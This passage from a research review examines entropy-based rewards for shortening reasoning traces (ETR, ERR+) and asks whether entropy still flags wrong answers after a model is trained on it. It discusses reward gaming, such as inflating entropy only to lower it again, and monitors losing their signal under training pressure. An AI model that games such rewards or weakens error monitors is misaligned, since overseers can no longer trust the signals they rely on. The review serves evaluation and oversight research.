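3. A running total carries most of the earlier drops forward: *Sₜ* = 0.9 *Sₜ*₋₁ + Δₜ, starting from *S*₁ = 0.
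4. The trend reward *R* is the sum of the running totals. A correct trace earns 1 + λ*R*, where λ sets the weight of the trend, and an incorrect trace earns −1.

The sum of the entropy drops equals the first entropy minus the last, so it doesn't depend on the shape of the curve in between. The trend reward is higher when entropy falls early, as these invented traces show.

| Entropy at four steps (nats) | Sum of drops | Trend reward |
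|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.17 |
| 1.0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.65 |
| 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The researchers trained three models on 7,000 mathematics problems and tested them on AMC 2023, AIME 2024, MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 58.1% | 68.0% | 8,500 | 2,800 |
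| Qwen3-4B | 69.5% | 77.1% | 8,700 | 4,400 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | 79.1% | 8,900 | 5,100 |

The traces are clearly shorter, but the trend reward's contribution to the accuracy gain is less clear. The results don't include a model trained only on correctness. The nearest comparison is a version that rewarded correctness and the plain sum of drops, which averaged 63.4% with the DeepSeek model and achieved about half of the improvement. The original model also scored only 24.2% on GPQA-Diamond, roughly what guessing among four options would give. Its traces there averaged 11,300 tokens under a limit of 16,384, so many were probably cut off before reaching an answer. Shorter traces would raise accuracy on those questions even if the model's reasoning hadn't improved.

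It is also unclear why the traces got shorter. The running total stays positive for some time after a drop in entropy, so extra steps at constant entropy still add to the reward, although *ETR* argues that an extra step does so only if it keeps reducing uncertainty. In the first invented trace, stopping after the second step would give a reward of 0.80 instead of 2.17. Something else in the training must have outweighed this incentive.

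When the correctness reward was removed and the DeepSeek model was rewarded only for falling entropy, its average accuracy fell to 49.2%, below where it started. Its traces shrank to about 700 tokens on MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond.

### ERR+

*ERR+*, published in August 2026, rewards drops from one token to the next and ignores rises. In the first of its two training phases, the score of a trace with *T* reasoning tokens is

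Σ max(*Hₜ*₋₁ − *Hₜ* − 0.01, 0) / log(*T* + 1)

A correct trace earns 1 plus 0.3 times this score, up to 1.5. An incorrect one earns 0.1, or nothing if the software can't read its answer. Because rises in entropy don't lower the score, a trace whose entropy goes 1.0, 0.2, 1.0, 0.2 scores twice as high as one that goes 1.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2. Entropy Trend Reward would score the second trace higher.

The second phase drops the entropy score and rewards correct responses for being shorter than other responses to the same problem. The researchers trained four models on GSM8K and tested them on five benchmarks. The table compares the results with those from training with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and a reward for correctness alone.

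| Model | Before training | GRPO | ERR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.0%, 6,818 tokens | 64.2%, 7,240 | 68.4%, 5,450 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79.2%, 5,012 tokens | 79.4%, 5,509 | 82.5%, 4,495 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.3%, 5,744 tokens | 81.8%, 5,687 | 84.2%, 5,193 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.0%, 6,025 tokens | 81.7%, 6,269 | 84.0%, 5,651 |

The 68.4% for the smallest model is the best of four runs, which averaged 66.1%. For the two Qwen3 models, the paper reports lower average lengths (4,752 and 5,451 tokens), but these don't match its results for the five benchmarks. Most of the shortening comes from the second phase. After the first phase alone, the smallest model averaged 6,625 tokens.

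The published formula also makes it doubtful that the first phase rewarded entropy drops at all. A correct trace earns the maximum reward of 1.5 once its score reaches 1.67. After the first phase, the smallest model's traces on GSM8K averaged 1,612 tokens and contained about 281 nats of drops, for a score of about 38. Nearly every correct trace would therefore earn the maximum, whatever its entropy curve. GRPO uses only differences between rewards for the same problem, so this would be almost the same as rewarding correctness alone. Either the software differs from the formula, or the gains over GRPO came from something else, such as the researchers' choice of runs and checkpoints.

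### Did entropy still predict correctness?

Neither paper tested whether the signals still separate right answers from wrong ones after a model is trained on them. *ETR* does check that entropy falls more consistently over a trace after training, but this shows only that the model learned the rewarded pattern.

*ERR+* checks whether models inflate entropy to lower it again. The ratio of total rises to total drops stayed near 1, which the researchers take as a good sign, but rises and drops nearly cancel in any long trace, including one that oscillates artificially. Entropy also changed direction fewer times per trace, 610 compared with 1,013 under GRPO. But the traces were shorter, and the rate hardly changed, at about 46 per 100 tokens compared with 44.

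In another of their results, drops of more than 0.5 nats became about twice as frequent on GSM8K after the first training phase, rising from 6.5 to 12.8 per 100 tokens, while accuracy rose only from 84.6% to 88.1%. A monitor that counted these drops would overestimate the improvement in accuracy.

They tested the drops' meaning only indirectly, by deleting stretches of text without large drops and having the model continue from what remained. The model still reached the right answer in 72.4% of cases before training and 84.3% after the first phase, which suggests that the deleted text had become less necessary. But they used only traces that had been correct, so the test can't show whether large drops are rarer in wrong ones.

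One reason to expect the signal to lose some meaning is that both entropy rewards give a wrong trace the same amount whether or not its entropy falls. A model that learns to lower its entropy in every trace can therefore increase its reward on correct traces without reducing it on wrong ones. The evidence for the signal was also already mixed, since Wei, Kim and colleagues found in *InfoDensity* that the entropy drop at a single step predicted correctness about as well as chance.

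### Entropy collapse

Next-token entropy usually falls during reinforcement learning, even when the reward depends only on correctness. Researchers call this "entropy collapse" when the fall is severe. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*. The model's average entropy started near 0.25 nats, dropped sharply in the first 50 training steps and then approached zero.

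GRPO samples several responses to each problem. It raises the probability of tokens in responses that earn more reward than the group's average and lowers the probability of tokens in the others. If one token has a probability of 80% and another has 20%, the entropy is 0.50 nats. Raising the first token to 90% after a success reduces entropy to 0.33, while lowering it to 70% after a failure increases entropy to 0.61. These effects would roughly cancel if likely tokens led to success no more often than unlikely ones. In a fairly capable model, likely tokens tend to lead to success more often, so the probabilities become more concentrated. Cui and colleagues described this mechanism in 2025.

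Jin, Gao and colleagues (*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, 2025) tested part of this explanation by training only on tokens from certain responses. Entropy collapsed most severely when they left out below-average responses and stayed high when they left out above-average ones.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 responses per question from two small Qwen2.5 models. After reinforcement learning, the entropy of their final answers was lower at every level of difficulty, including on questions the original models almost never got right. On those questions, the trained models often settled on a wrong answer.

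Jin and colleagues also compared the average log-probability of right and wrong responses. Before training, right responses generally had higher values. GRPO raised the values for both groups and narrowed the gap between them. Adding a reward for low entropy strengthened this effect, while adding one for high entropy weakened it. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a worse AUROC. If the gap and the spread within each group both halve, the two groups overlap as much as before.

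Other kinds of training can have mixed effects. In the models that Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues compared, answer entropy usually tracked the probability of the right answer more closely after instruction tuning. But instruction tuning often worsens calibration.

### Why an old threshold may fail

Suppose a model's correct traces average 0.20 nats of entropy and its wrong ones 0.30, and a monitor flags any trace above 0.25. If further training lowers these averages to 0.02 and 0.03, the monitor may never flag anything, even if entropy still ranks the traces as well as before. A new threshold would fix this, but no threshold will help if training has destroyed the ranking.

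A model's entropy can depend more on the training method than on the model's ability. Jin and colleagues trained the same base model with several versions of GRPO. Three of the resulting models averaged 44% to 45% on mathematics but ended with entropies of 0.018, 0.118 and 0.539 nats. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) describes ways to raise and lower entropy on a chosen schedule during training.

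In *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025), average entropy fell during training, but spikes (tokens with an entropy above 6.8) became more common, though they remained rare. Measures based on layers may also need new thresholds after training. According to *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026), the entropy of provisional predictions in Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell below 2.5 nats by layer 10, but in a version trained with reinforcement learning it stayed above 5 nats until layers 15 to 20.

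### Testing the signal before and after training

The shorter traces make answers cheaper, but a developer who also uses entropy to detect errors may lose a working monitor. More generally, training pressure on traces can make them less informative to overseers. Developers can avoid training on entropy by rewarding brevity directly, but this may reduce accuracy. In the *ETR* experiments, O1-Pruner, a method of this kind, cut Qwen3-4B's traces to 3,600 tokens with 68.0% accuracy, compared with 4,400 tokens and 77.1% for Entropy Trend Reward.

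*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) is the closest available test of what happens to the signal under training. It trained Qwen2.5-7B to state, at each step of a task, how likely it was to succeed. The reward for a stated confidence *c* was 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Unlike the entropy rewards, this one penalizes false certainty. If the true chance of success is 30%, the average reward is 0.79 for stating 30% and 0.43 for stating 90%.

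The table shows the AUROC of stated confidence and low token entropy as predictors of success in recorded attempts at household tasks (ALFWorld), text games (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop).

| Tasks | Confidence, before | Confidence, after | Entropy, before | Entropy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.741 | 0.660 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.667 | 0.399 |
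| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.806 | 0.430 |

Stated confidence became a better predictor, while entropy became a worse one on all three sets of tasks. On two of them, entropy's score ended below 0.5, so the model tended to be more certain at steps in failed attempts than in successful ones. The WebShop figures rest on only about 20 successful steps. The training also rewarded the model for copying recorded actions, which could have lowered its entropy even without the reward for confidence. Neither reward involved entropy, so the change in entropy was a side effect of training, and the experiment doesn't test what happens when entropy is the target.

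A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same problems, one rewarded only for correctness and the other also given an entropy reward. Researchers would then measure the AUROC of the entropy signal in the original model and both copies, on held-out problems of the same kind and on problems from other fields. If the AUROC fell only in the copy with the entropy reward, that reward would be the likely cause. If it fell equally in both copies, ordinary reinforcement learning could explain the loss.

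The comparison should use right and wrong attempts at the same problem, and adjust for length because training shortens the traces. It also needs many problems that each version of the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. When Hathidara compared attempts at the same ALFWorld task in a separate experiment, only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training, too few to measure a modest change.
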